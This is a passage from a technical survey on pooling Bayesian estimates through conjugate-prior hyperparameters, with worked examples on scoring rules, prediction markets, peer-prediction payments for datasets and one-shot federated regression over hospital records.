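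| Common prior | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Agent A | 3 | (6, 4) | 1.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| Agent B | 8 | (8, 9) | 0.89 | 0.111 | 1.111 |
| Pooled | 11 | (14, 12) | 1.17 | 0.083 | 1.083 |

The variance of the forecast is 1 + 1/n, where 1 comes from the next reading's noise and 1/n from the uncertainty about θ, so more data cannot bring it below 1.

It is easy to pool the means wrongly. Frongillo and colleagues give the pooled mean as

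(μ + Σ n_i μ_i) / (N + 1),

where μ is the prior mean, n_i is agent i's number of readings, and μ_i is agent i's estimate. This is correct if μ_i is the average of the agent's readings. A's average is 2 and B's is 1, so the formula gives (0 + 6 + 8)/12 = 1.17. But the paper describes μ_i as the estimate the agent holds after combining the readings with the prior. Those estimates are 1.5 and 0.89, and the formula then gives 0.97. Both have already moved toward the prior mean of 0, so the prior enters the calculation three times. The paper also gives the variance of the pooled forecast as 1/(N + 1), which is the variance of θ.

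A principal with one check reading can recover n from the variance V of an agent's forecast, since n = 1/(V − 1). Small errors matter, as they did with the birds. The standard deviations of A's and B's forecasts are 1.12 and 1.05. If both agents round to 1.1, the principal credits each with about 3.8 readings and gets a pooled mean of 1.33.

### Thermometers of different quality

If a reading's noise has variance σ² instead of 1, its density is proportional to exp(xθ/σ² − θ²/(2σ²)). The update becomes

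(ν, n) → (ν + x/σ², n + 1/σ²).

Suppose A's thermometer is better than B's, with a noise variance of ¼. Each of A's readings then counts as four ordinary ones, so A's hyperparameter update is (24, 12) instead of (6, 3). Adding B's (8, 8) and the prior gives (32, 21), and the pooled mean is 1.52.

Subtracting the prior from 21 leaves 20, although A and B took only eleven readings. The principal has recovered the total precision, in units of one ordinary reading, and can't tell how many readings produced it. She doesn't need to know that for the forecast. Nor does she need to know how good each thermometer is, as long as its owner does. If A's thermometer were really an ordinary one, she would still get 1.52, when the right answer is 1.17. (When nobody knows the noise variance, the agents' records must also include sums of squares.)

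### Showing precision with a bet

*Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2007) describes a betting platform for situations where information is costly and varies in quality. Participants first decide whether to pay for information, then report a forecast and choose the size of a bet, which indicates how precise their information is. The principal can use that precision to weight the forecasts.

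The following rule is an illustration, not the platform's own formula. An agent reports a forecast r and chooses a stake b. After taking a check reading x, the principal pays

b(2 − (x − r)²) − b²/2.

The 2 is the variance of a forecast based on the prior alone. For any positive stake, the agent does best by reporting their true mean, and the expected value of (x − r)² is then 1 + 1/n. The expected payment is

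b(1 − 1/n) − b²/2,

which is highest at b = 1 − 1/n. So A stakes 0.75, B stakes 0.89, and someone who knows only the prior stakes nothing. The principal computes n = 1/(1 − b), which gives 4 for A and 9 for B. Betting more than this is a mistake for A, because A's forecast isn't accurate enough to justify the larger stake.

The rule also affects who takes part. With the best stake, the expected payment is (1 − 1/n)²/2. An agent's first reading adds 0.125 to it, the second 0.097, the third 0.059 and the fourth 0.039. An agent who can get readings for 0.05 each will buy three, while one whose readings cost more than 0.125 each will stay out. Fang and colleagues likewise aim to select people who have relatively precise information at a low cost.

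Ideally, agents would buy information only when it is worth more to the principal than it costs them. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010) show how to arrange this in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*. If the principal values a reduction in the variance of θ, the payment 2 − (x − r)² has an expected value of 1 − 1/n, which is exactly how much the agent's readings reduce that variance. This payment alone elicits only the mean, so they add a second scoring rule that elicits the spread. By choosing the second rule, they can make the expected total any continuous function of the spread. The result requires the possible means and spreads to be bounded.

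The value of a report also depends on what the other agents know. A's readings alone reduce the variance of θ by 0.75 and B's by 0.89, but together they reduce it by only 0.92. A principal who paid each agent the stand-alone value would pay 1.64 for information worth 0.92, and would encourage both to collect too much. Once she has A's readings, B's eight add only 0.17. Fang and colleagues refer to their separate working paper on recruiting sets of experts. *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, by Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues, splits the problem into two stages. The principal first gets agents to reveal their costs, then buys an estimate with a minimum precision. Frongillo and colleagues leave the cost of collecting data as an open question for conjugate priors in general.

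The 2010 paper also deals with experts who care what the principal does with their forecasts. The principal can restore an expert's incentive to report honestly by subtracting the expert's gain from her action from the payment, but she has to know exactly how much money each possible action is worth to the expert.

Inferring precision from bets is harder if people dislike risk. *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* notes that a risk-averse person tends to spread bets across the possible outcomes, so their bets imply a flatter distribution than the one they believe. Its method first has participants trade in a separate market to measure their attitudes to risk. Under the rule above, if caution led A to stake 0.6 instead of 0.75, the principal would credit A with 1.5 readings instead of three, and the pooled mean would fall to 1.12.

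The size of a wager indicates precision only if the payment rule gives better-informed people a reason to wager more. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a market in which players attach wagers to complete predictive distributions, and changing the wagers changes the combined forecast. If wealth determined how much people wagered, such a market would give more weight to rich people's forecasts.

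### A price that works as a running average

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoffs depend on a future observation. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, study markets with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. Each share pays φ(x). When s shares are outstanding, someone who buys δ more pays C(s + δ) − C(s), where C is a cost function. Their proposal is to use the function g(θ) from the exponential family as C. Each part of the market then corresponds to a part of the statistical model:

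| Market | Exponential family | Normal, variance 1 | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a share | φ(x) | x | 1 for heads, 0 for tails |
| Shares outstanding | θ | s | s, the log odds of heads |
| Cost function | g(θ) | s²/2 | log(1 + e^s) |
| Price | g′(θ), the mean of φ(x) | s | e^s/(1 + e^s) |

Suppose the price in a normal market is 10, and a trader who cares only about expected profit thinks x will average 11.5. Buying 1.5 shares costs 11.5²/2 − 10²/2 = 16.125 and raises the price to 11.5. The trader expects to receive 1.5 × 11.5 = 17.25, for an expected profit of 1.125. Any further share would cost more than 11.5, so the trader stops there. The actual profit equals the amount by which the trade improved the market's logarithmic score. If x turns out to be 12, both are 1.875.

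A trader like this moves the price to their own expectation. If traders ignored what they could infer from the price about other people's data, the final price would be the last trader's expectation, and the market would not pool the traders' data.

Abernethy and colleagues therefore consider traders who treat the current price as the mean of an imaginary sample and combine it with their own data. Suppose the market opens at 10, everyone gives that price the weight of one sample, and each trader has a sample of the same size. If the price already reflects k samples, counting the opening price, a trader with a sample mean of y moves it to

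(k × price + y) / (k + 1).

Bob arrives first with a sample mean of 13 and moves the price to (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5. Carol has a sample mean of 16 and moves it to (2 × 11.5 + 16)/3 = 13. This is the average of 10, 13 and 16, and it is the mean that someone with both samples would have reached from the same prior. The traders have pooled their data without showing it to anyone. (The paper sets k to the number of earlier traders, which would give the opening price no weight. It has to count as one sample to produce the average that the paper describes.)

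Carol needs to know k, because a price of 11.5 could be based on two samples or two hundred. Abernethy and colleagues suggest that the market post the number of trades so far, but this count is enough only if all the samples are the same size.

If Carol's sample were three times the size of Bob's, the right price after her trade would be (10 + 13 + 3 × 16)/5 = 14.2. Carol knows her own sample size, so she could move the price there. But the next trader, Dave, would see two trades and assume that 14.2 was based on three samples of equal size, when it was based on the equivalent of five. If his sample had a mean of 10 and was the same size as Bob's, he would move the price to 13.15 instead of 13.5.

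Dave can't correct this by studying Carol's trade, because a single sample with a mean of 19.6 would also have moved the price from 11.5 to 14.2. Like a forecast for a coin, the price shows ν/n but not n. Posting the total number of observations would solve the problem, but the market would have to rely on traders to report their own counts.

Frongillo and colleagues have each agent report only once, partly because repeated trading can lead to complicated strategic behavior and make it harder to see what each agent knows.

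### When risk aversion sets the weights

Many traders won't stake enough to move the price all the way to their own expectation. Abernethy and colleagues model this with exponential utility, in which a trader values wealth w at −e^(−aw)/a. A larger a means more risk aversion. The traders in this model don't learn from the price. One whose belief about the outcome has natural parameter θ̂ moves the market from θ to

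(θ̂ + aθ) / (1 + a).

When several such traders keep trading until nobody wants to trade again, the market settles at

(θ + Σ θ̂_i/a_i) / (1 + Σ 1/a_i),

where θ is now the opening state. This is a weighted average of the opening state and the traders' natural parameters, with more weight on traders who tolerate more risk.

For normal outcomes with variance 1, the natural parameter is the mean. Suppose A and B trade on the cold store's next reading, starting from a price of 0, with a = 1 for both. A buys until the price is 0.75. B, who expects 0.89, raises it to 0.82. A then sells a little, because at the higher price the expected gain from holding all of A's shares no longer justifies the risk. The price settles at (0 + 1.5 + 0.89)/3 = 0.80, well below the pooled mean of 1.17.

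The formula doesn't include sample sizes. It describes A's belief as a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 1, as if A were certain of θ, so A would make the same trades after three thousand readings as after three. Allowing for the traders' uncertainty about θ barely helps. Each trader's weight becomes 1/(aV), where V is the variance of the forecast, which gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.9, and the price settles at 0.74. Since V is 2 with no data and approaches 1 with unlimited data, even a perfectly informed trader gets only twice the weight of someone who has seen nothing. Most of the risk in the bet comes from noise in the next reading, which past data can't remove.

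Even if risk tolerance matched precision, so that 1/a was 4 for A and 9 for B, the formula would give (0 + 6 + 8)/14 = 1.00. This is still too low, because the prior counts three times, in A's belief, B's belief and the opening price. *"Hidden Profiles" in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2017) similarly finds that the market in its own model gives public information more weight than is efficient.

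The market's designer can reduce the influence of the opening price. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, use the same model of traders and divide the market's error into three parts:

- sampling error, because the traders have only noisy estimates of the truth
- market-maker bias, because the cost function affects how much people trade
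- convergence error, because the price may not have settled yet

The bias and the convergence error depend on a liquidity setting, which determines how large a trade must be to move the price. In the formula above, this setting is the weight on the opening state. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises A and B's final price from 0.80 to 1.14, but the market then needs more trades to settle. As the setting approaches zero, the price approaches 1.19, the plain average of A's and B's means. This average is close to 1.17 only because two errors nearly cancel. It gives A too much weight, which raises the price, and counts the prior twice, which lowers it.

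In their model, the sampling error disappears as the number of traders grows. This requires the traders' estimates to be right on average, which they aren't when each trader has combined a little data with the same prior. If the cold store is at 2 degrees and each trader has one reading, their posterior means will average 1. Thousands of them would settle on a price near 1, while the pooled forecast would be close to 2.

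### Other traders, other averages

The kind of average depends on the traders' attitudes to risk. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, review several cases for yes-or-no events in which traders learn nothing from the price. With exponential utility and equal risk aversion, the log odds of the price are the average of the traders' log odds. With logarithmic utility, and wealth unrelated to beliefs, the price is the average of their probabilities. Neither average can be higher than the highest individual forecast. The fifty people in the earlier example each forecast 0.667, so the price in both markets would be 0.667 instead of 0.98.

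If traders are indifferent to risk and limited only by their wealth, the price may be far from their average belief. Bergemann and Ottaviani describe Manski's result that a price of p is consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 0.5, the average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) also warns that budget limits can make it doubtful that prices usefully summarize beliefs.

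Budgets can help when the same people trade in many markets. Abernethy and colleagues limit each trader to moving the price part of the way toward their belief, in proportion to what they can afford. Moving the normal market from 10 to 11.5 costs about 16, so a trader with a budget of 8 can move it about halfway. An ill-informed trader can never add more to the market's total logarithmic loss than their initial budget. Well-informed traders expect to make money, and so gain influence over time. Their budgets then reflect their past success, which is some guide to the quality of their information but doesn't show how many observations they have on the current question.

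A market can reach the pooled forecast in a rational expectations equilibrium, where traders work out what the price implies about other people's information and take it into account. Bergemann and Ottaviani show that, for a yes-or-no event, the price can then reveal all the relevant private information. If the traders also share a prior, the price is the pooled forecast. The assumptions are strong, since everyone must know everyone else's preferences and priors, and how their information relates to the event.

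Such a price still wouldn't show how many observations it reflects. For measurements, the principal could find out by adding a contract that pays x², as Abernethy and colleagues do in one of their examples. If the prices in the cold-store market matched the pooled forecast, they would be 1.167 for x and 2.444 for x². The variance would be 2.444 − 1.167² = 1.083, which gives n = 12. Subtracting 1 for the prior leaves eleven readings.

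## Buying datasets without a check observation

Scoring rules and markets both base payments on an observed outcome. A principal who is buying data may not have one, but she can base payments on comparisons between the agents' datasets, which is called peer prediction. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) apply this idea to whole datasets in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*. They assume that the datasets are independent given θ, that everyone accepts the same prior, and that the principal can check identities, so each agent submits only one dataset.

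### A payment computed from hyperparameters

If agents A and B report the datasets D_A and D_B, the principal pays each of them

log [ p(D_A, D_B) / (p(D_A) p(D_B)) ].

The ratio is the joint probability of the two datasets divided by the probability they would have if they were independent. Its logarithm is the datasets' pointwise mutual information.

With a conjugate prior, the principal can compute this from hyperparameters alone. Let h(ν, n) be the log normalizer, the logarithm of the integral of exp(θ·ν − n g(θ)) over θ. Averaging the probability of a dataset D over the prior gives

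p(D) = (product of the factors b(x)) × exp(h(posterior) − h(prior)).

Writing this out for D_A, for D_B and for the two together, the factors b(x) cancel and leave

payment = h(both) + h(neither) − h(A) − h(B).

Here "neither" means the prior's hyperparameters, and "both" means the pooled hyperparameters from the usual addition rule.

For a coin, exp(h) is (α−1)!(β−1)!/(α+β−1)! when α and β are whole numbers. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 1), A reports 3 heads and 1 tail, and B reports two other flips, both heads.

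| Data | Beta distribution | exp(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1) | 1 |
| A | (4, 2) | 1/20 |
| B | (3, 1) | 1/3 |
| Both | (6, 2) | 1/42 |

Each agent earns log(60/42) = 0.357. If B had reported two tails, each would owe 0.847.

The ratio also appears in Dietrich's pooling formula, which multiplies the two posteriors and divides by the prior. The area under the resulting curve is 60/42, and the curve must be rescaled to become a probability density, so a principal who pools posteriors this way has already computed the payment.

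### Why honesty is the best reply to honesty

The payment can also be written as

log p(D_B | D_A) − log p(D_B).

A cannot influence the second term. The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to the forecast of B's data that A's report implies. Under A's report, two heads have probability 4/6 × 5/7 = 0.476, compared with 0.333 under the prior. B's dataset serves as the check observation, and if B is honest, A expects to earn the most by being honest too. With more than two agents, the principal scores each one against the pooled data of all the others.

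The argument fails if B isn't honest. Suppose A and B agree that each will report 1,000 heads, whatever they have seen. Under the formula, each is then paid log(1001²/2001), or about 6.2. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to misreport, but agents who can coordinate may find an equilibrium that pays more.

### What it costs to exaggerate

A could also exaggerate without B's help, by claiming 7 heads and 3 tails. A's posterior would then appear to be Beta(8, 4) instead of Beta(4, 2). Both forecast heads with probability 2/3, so if B has only one flip, A's expected payment is the same either way. (This is the problem that made a second check flip necessary earlier.)

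If B has two flips, the two reports imply different forecasts:

| B's flips | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.476 | 0.381 | 0.143 |
| A claims 7 heads, 3 tails | 0.462 | 0.410 | 0.128 |

A's expected loss from lying is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the first row to the second, weighted by the first row. It is 0.002, out of an expected payment of 0.100. A would gain from the lie whenever B saw one head and one tail.

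The loss grows with the size of B's dataset:

| B's flips | A's expected payment if honest | Expected loss from claiming 7 heads, 3 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.034 |
| Unlimited | 0.362 | 0.177 |

An agent who wants to control the pooled forecast can therefore do so at little expected loss when the other datasets are small. If B has two flips, A could claim millions of flips, two thirds of them heads, for an expected loss of only 0.010. The pooled forecast would stay at about 0.667 whatever B reported.

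Some other ways of valuing data reward exaggeration. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that duplicating data can raise a dataset's value when value is measured by the information gained about the parameters. One such measure is the average log ratio of posterior to prior density. It is 0.36 for A's real data and 0.64 for the exaggerated data.

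### When a lie is certain to cost something

Lying may leave an agent's expected payment unchanged, even if it can never raise it, as when B has only one flip. Chen, Shen and Zheng call a payment "sensitive" if any report that leads to the wrong posterior lowers the agent's expected payment, provided the other agents' reports lead to correct posteriors. Reports that lead to the correct posterior all earn the same, even if their data are invented, but they don't harm the pooled forecast.

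When θ has m possible values, each giving a different distribution of data, the payment is sensitive if the other agents together hold at least m − 1 observations. For example, if a coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of heads, one flip from the other agents is enough.

For a conjugate prior over a continuous θ, the condition is that any two reports with different hyperparameters must give different probabilities to some dataset the other agents could have. The paper concludes that coin flips with a beta prior meet this condition, but its proof compares possible peer datasets of different sizes, at least one of which has two or more flips. The conclusion is false if everyone knows that B has exactly one flip.

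The paper is too pessimistic about normal measurements with a known variance. It says that the payment depends only on the sample sizes, so agents could misreport their readings without penalty. This leaves out part of the normalizer. For measurements with variance 1,

h(ν, n) = ν²/(2n) − ½ log n + a constant,

which depends on the readings through ν. In the cold-store example, A had three readings that summed to 6 and B had eight that summed to 8. The correct payment is 0.66. If B's readings had summed to −8 instead, it would be −7.34. The paper's formula gives 0.55 in both cases.

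With the full normalizer, the payment is sensitive even if B has only one reading, because the mean and variance of A's forecast for that reading determine both of A's hyperparameters. If A reported the right number of readings but raised its posterior mean by one degree, it would expect to lose 0.4.

### Staying within a budget

A logarithm can be negative or very large, while sellers want to be sure of not owing money and a principal has a limited budget. Chen, Shen and Zheng solve this by rescaling. If L and R are the lowest and highest possible scores, and the budget is shared among m agents, an agent with score s receives

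(budget/m) × (s − L)/(R − L).

L and R must not depend on the reports, so rescaling doesn't change which report is best. It does make the difference in payment between honest and false reports much smaller. Suppose A and B can each report up to ten flips and the budget is $100. Scores run from −10.38, when one agent reports ten heads and the other ten tails, to 1.75, when both report ten heads. With a score of 0.357, A and B receive $44.25 each. An agent who submitted no data would score zero and receive $42.78. If B has two flips, claiming 7 heads and 3 tails lowers A's payment by less than one cent on average.

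The paper acknowledges that someone with no data can make money by submitting fake data, and that fake accounts would make this worse. The problem comes from guaranteeing that nobody pays the principal.

Finding L and R can also be difficult. The paper gives limits for normal data that depend only on the number of readings, but these rely on the incomplete normalizer. The true score is bounded only if the readings are. If the principal can compute the probability of every dataset the other agents might have, as with coin flips, she can instead apply the quadratic rule to A's implied forecast, which keeps payments bounded.

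Another solution works for any distribution but requires repeated purchases. Each day, a new θ is drawn from the same prior, such as the bias of a new coin, and the agents have new data about it. The principal waits a day before paying, then compares A's data from yesterday with the other agents' data from yesterday and from today. Today's data concern a different coin, so the second comparison measures how well A's report fits unrelated data. A's score rises with the fit to yesterday's data and falls with the fit to today's.

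The principal can choose a formula that keeps this score within fixed limits, and honesty remains an equilibrium. On the last day there is no later data to compare with, so she uses the one-time payment or splits that day's budget equally. Submitting nothing would still earn 68% of the maximum under the paper's suggested formula, which is based on the logistic function.

### Tests on real datasets

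The 2020 paper has no experiments, but later work tests the measure and related payments. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, use it to score a dataset against a test set. They show that the ratio equals

(posterior from the first dataset × posterior from the second) / (prior × posterior from both),

where every density is taken at the same value of θ, and any value will do. At a 0.5 chance of heads, for example, the coin densities give 1.25 × 0.75/(1 × 0.656) = 1.43, which is 60/42 again.

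They built pairs of image datasets whose true mutual information they knew, then estimated it using approximate posteriors from a simple classifier. With 100 images per dataset, the rank correlation between the estimated and true values was about 0.97 on each of three image collections. The best competing method reached between 0.63 and 0.77. This shows that the measure can be computed accurately for complicated data, but it doesn't show how sellers would respond to the measure.

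Sim and colleagues simulated dishonest sellers. They also found that when there are only two sellers, the 2020 payment always gives both the same amount, even if one has far more data, because the formula is symmetric. Their alternative uses the Shapley value, which averages the improvement a seller's data make when added to every possible group of the others. In one test with a separate validation set, a seller with 400 data points earned 0.098 and one with 300 earned 0.066.

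They also designed a version without a validation set. The principal sets aside part of each seller's data and uses it to score the other sellers. She must not use it to score the seller who supplied it, because that seller could make the two parts fit each other. In simulations with three sellers, one of them tried submitting half its data, three copies of everything, or data with added errors, among other tricks. On every dataset they report, that seller earned the most by submitting its data honestly.

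A spending cap can remove this advantage. In a test with a validation set, honest data and triplicate data were both worth more than the cap of 0.06, so both earned the same payment.

### When the principal doesn't know the model

All these payments require the principal to know the prior and how the data depend on θ. Otherwise, she has to learn how A's and B's reports are related from many pairs of reports. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study how many pairs she needs in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*. Each pair concerns a separate task, such as a new coin, and has the same unknown joint distribution. They require an expected payment that is zero when the reports are unrelated and never rises when an agent distorts its reports in the same way on every task. Colluders who always reported 1,000 heads would therefore have an expected payment of zero.

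Ordinary mutual information has these properties, but no payment based on a fixed number of pairs has an expected value exactly equal to it. With three pairs or fewer, the only payment that meets the requirements always has an expected value of zero. With four or five pairs of yes-or-no reports, the only possible expected payment, up to scale, is the square of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, a measure that Kong introduced earlier. With six pairs, other expected payments are also possible.

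In one four-task version, each agent receives 8/3 if two tasks produce one combination of answers and the other two produce the same combination with both answers reversed. Each agent owes 4/3 if all four combinations occur once, and otherwise receives nothing. If each task has a new coin with a Beta(1, 1) prior, and A and B each see a separate flip of it, the expected payment is 0.11. It would be 1 if the coins were fair and A and B always agreed.

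Fewer tasks can be enough if their number can vary. Aznag and colleagues give a payment, based on the quadratic rule, that needs three pairs on average for any number of possible answers. However, an agent can raise this payment by giving answers that prolong the questioning. A slower version doesn't pay more for a longer session.

Datasets need far more tasks than yes-or-no answers do. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that if each agent has k possible reports, 2k tasks are necessary and sufficient. If both agents flip each coin ten times, each agent has eleven possible head counts to report, so the principal would need 22 coins. If A has more possible reports than B, as when A always sees four flips and B always sees two, every payment that uses a fixed number of tasks and meets the requirements gives A an expected value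 of zero.

These results assume that agents treat each task separately. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that under the determinant payment, honesty is still a best response when an agent can look at all the tasks before reporting, if the other agents use the same strategy on every task. If their strategies vary across tasks, honesty may not be a best response.

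Even with unlimited tasks, payments of this kind can't stop every exaggeration. Kong shows that they must stay the same when an agent consistently swaps the labels of its reports. For example, A's expected payment wouldn't change if A always reported "7 heads and 3 tails" after seeing 3 heads and 1 tail, and "3 heads and 1 tail" after seeing 7 heads and 3 tails. To penalize that lie, the principal has to know what each report implies about the coin, which it learns from the prior and the model.

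## Hospital records: regression without sharing patients' data

Hospitals that want to study their patients together usually have no reason to lie to each other, but privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, often stop them from sharing individual records. They can still fit a linear regression together without sharing those records. Linear regression predicts an outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay, from a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics, such as age and existing illnesses. Because it has a conjugate prior, the hospitals can combine the information in their records by adding up a few sums from each hospital.

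### One characteristic, two hospitals

Suppose the outcome y depends on a single characteristic x:

y = βx + noise.

Here β is the unknown slope, and the noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Say everyone knows that σ² is 1. As a function of β, the density of y is then proportional to

exp(β·xy − β²x²/2).

Each patient therefore adds xy to ν and x² to n. A patient with x = 2 counts as much as four patients with x = 1, because the slope has a larger effect on that patient's outcome.

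The prior has ν_0 = 0 and n_0 = 2, so it contributes 2 to Σx² and nothing to Σxy. Hospital A's patients have Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 20, and hospital B's have Σx² = 40 and Σxy = 60.

| | Σxy with the prior | Σx² with the prior | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20 | 12 | 1.67 |
| Hospital B | 60 | 42 | 1.43 |
| Pooled | 80 | 52 | 1.54 |
| Pooled, counting the prior at both hospitals | 80 | 54 | 1.48 |

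As with the raffle tickets, the plain average of the two hospitals' results, 1.55, is close to the pooled figure only by luck.

Researchers often combine published results by meta-analysis, weighting each estimate by its precision. Here the precisions are 12 and 42, and the weighted average is 1.48, the figure that counts the prior twice. Precision weighting is correct when the estimates don't include a prior. It then gives 80/50 = 1.6, and the principal can add the prior afterward.

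### When nobody knows the noise variance

In practice σ² is unknown too. The joint conjugate prior for the slope and σ² is the normal–inverse-gamma distribution, which has four hyperparameters: a, b, m and Λ. The density of σ² is proportional to (σ²)^(−a−1) exp(−b/σ²). Given σ², the slope is normal with mean m and variance σ²/Λ.

Textbooks usually give the update for N patients in this form, with primes for the new values:

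Λ′ = Λ + Σx²

m′ = (Λm + Σxy)/Λ′

a′ = a + N/2

b′ = b + ½(Σy² + Λm² − Λ′m′²)

The rules for m and b don't look like addition, but they become addition when we rewrite the hyperparameters. Apart from powers of σ², the prior is the exponential of

−[(2b + Λm²) − 2β(Λm) + β²Λ] / (2σ²),

and the patients' data contribute the exponential of

−[Σy² − 2βΣxy + β²Σx²] / (2σ²).

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their matching terms: Σx² to Λ, Σxy to Λm, and Σy² to 2b + Λm². Each patient also adds one to 2a, through the power of σ².

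Suppose a and b both start at 2. Hospital A has 8 patients with Σy² = 48, and hospital B has 30 patients with Σy² = 120. The estimated noise variance is b/(a − 1).

| | 2a | Λ | Λm | 2b + Λm² | Slope | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Hospital A | 12 | 12 | 20 | 52 | 1.67 | 1.87 |
| Hospital B | 34 | 42 | 60 | 124 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Pooled | 42 | 52 | 80 | 172 | 1.54 | 1.22 |

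Subtracting the prior's 4 from 42 leaves 38 patients. A principal who added the changes in b directly would get a noise variance of 1.32 instead of 1.22, because each hospital's b depends on its own estimate of the slope, and the pooled estimate is different. For the next patient with x = 1, the pooled forecast has a mean of 1.54 and a variance of 1.22 × (1 + 1/52) = 1.25. Because σ² is still uncertain, the forecast follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

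With several characteristics, let X be a table with a row for each patient and a column for each characteristic, and let y be the list of outcomes. The three sums become XᵀX, Xᵀy and yᵀy. XᵀX contains a sum for every pair of columns, including each column paired with itself. Each sum multiplies the two entries for each patient and adds the products over all patients. With ten characteristics, a hospital sends 55 different numbers for XᵀX, ten for Xᵀy, one for yᵀy and its number of patients. That makes 67 numbers, whether it has 50 patients or 50,000.

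Each variable must also have the same meaning, coding and reference category at every hospital, as Pazira (2026) notes in *BFI*, a guide to software for pooling analyses from several centers. If each hospital measured age as a difference from its own patients' average, for example, the sums would refer to different variables, so adding them would be wrong.

### Length of stay in 538 hospitals

Luo, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm*, tested this kind of pooling on insurance records of 47,756 patients admitted with COVID-19 to 538 American hospitals in the first nine months of 2020. To find which characteristics were associated with longer stays, they analyzed all the records together, then repeated the analysis using only XᵀX, Xᵀy, yᵀy and the number of patients from each hospital. The two analyses gave identical estimates of the effects, their standard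 errors and the variation between hospitals.

The model allows a characteristic to have a different effect at each hospital. The effect at hospital i is β + u_i, where β is the average effect and u_i comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance V. Statisticians call this a linear mixed model.

The principal now needs each hospital's summary separately, because adding the hospitals' sums together would hide any differences between them, just as it would for two different coins.

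The separate summaries are enough to estimate the average effect across hospitals. A hospital's slope can differ from that average because of noise among its patients, which has variance σ²/Σx², or because the hospital itself is unusual, which has variance V. In the two-hospital example, the slopes from the data alone are 2 for A and 1.5 for B. If σ² is 1 and V is 0.1, the total variance is 0.2 for A and 0.125 for B. Weighting each slope by the inverse of its variance gives an average effect of 1.69, compared with 1.6 if V is zero. B has four times A's Σx² but gets only 1.6 times the weight, because more patients at B reduce the noise in its slope but not the variance between hospitals.

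With many characteristics, the usual formula for the likelihood (the probability of the data as a function of the unknowns) involves a matrix with a row and a column for every patient. Luo and colleagues use standard matrix identities to replace this matrix with a much smaller one built from XᵀX. They estimate β, σ² and V without a prior, either by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the data most probable, or by a related method called restricted maximum likelihood. Both methods need only the same sums from each hospital. These sums could also be used with a prior for V, but the posterior would no longer have a simple formula.

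They then obtained summaries from 11 data sources in the United States, Spain and South Korea, covering 120,609 patients. They divided one source, the insurer from the first study, into four regions, so the analysis had 14 sites. Patients admitted in the third quarter of 2020 stayed 6.3 days less than those admitted in the first quarter, after allowing for the other characteristics. Men stayed 0.6 days longer than women.

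Exact pooling couldn't fix problems in the data. The insurer's records may have overlapped with several of the other databases, and the researchers put the overlap at 14%. Adding summaries counts patients twice if they appear in two databases. The sources also didn't all define a COVID-19 admission the same way, and some didn't record race, so the second analysis left race out.

### One message instead of hundreds

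Federated learning means training a machine learning model on data that stay where they are. In the usual method, federated averaging, a server sends a model to every site. Each site trains the model further on its own data and sends it back. The server then averages the results and sends out the averaged model for another round. Training can take hundreds of rounds.

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, shows that one round is enough for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Its estimate is

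(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where λ sets the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. This is also the posterior mean under a normal prior centered on zero with Λ = λI. In the one-characteristic example, λ is 2. Each site sends XᵀX and Xᵀy, and the server adds them up and includes λI once. The sites never apply the prior themselves, so there is nothing to subtract.

The proof that this recovers the exact pooled estimate regroups sums in the same way as the addition rule. The abstract includes a condition on how well the sites' data cover the characteristics, but the theorem holds without it when λ is positive. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier exact method for linear regression, so that result isn't new.

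The experiments used only synthetic data. In the main one, 20 sites each had 500 records with 100 characteristics.

| | Prediction error | Data sent by all sites |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.0100 | 0.82 MB |
| Federated averaging, 100 rounds | 0.0103 | 1.60 MB |
| Federated averaging, 200 rounds | 0.0102 | 3.20 MB |
| Federated averaging, 500 rounds | 0.0102 | 8.00 MB |
| All records in one place | 0.0100 | none |

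According to the abstract, the method needs up to 38 times less communication, but these figures show a saving of between 2 and 10 times. Another table in the paper gives savings of 10 to 80 times, apparently because it compares one site's message with the messages from all 20 sites under federated averaging. With d characteristics and R rounds, uploads should shrink by a factor of 2R/(d + 3). For 200 rounds, this factor is 7.5 with 50 characteristics, but with 400 there is no saving, because the size of XᵀX grows with the square of d.

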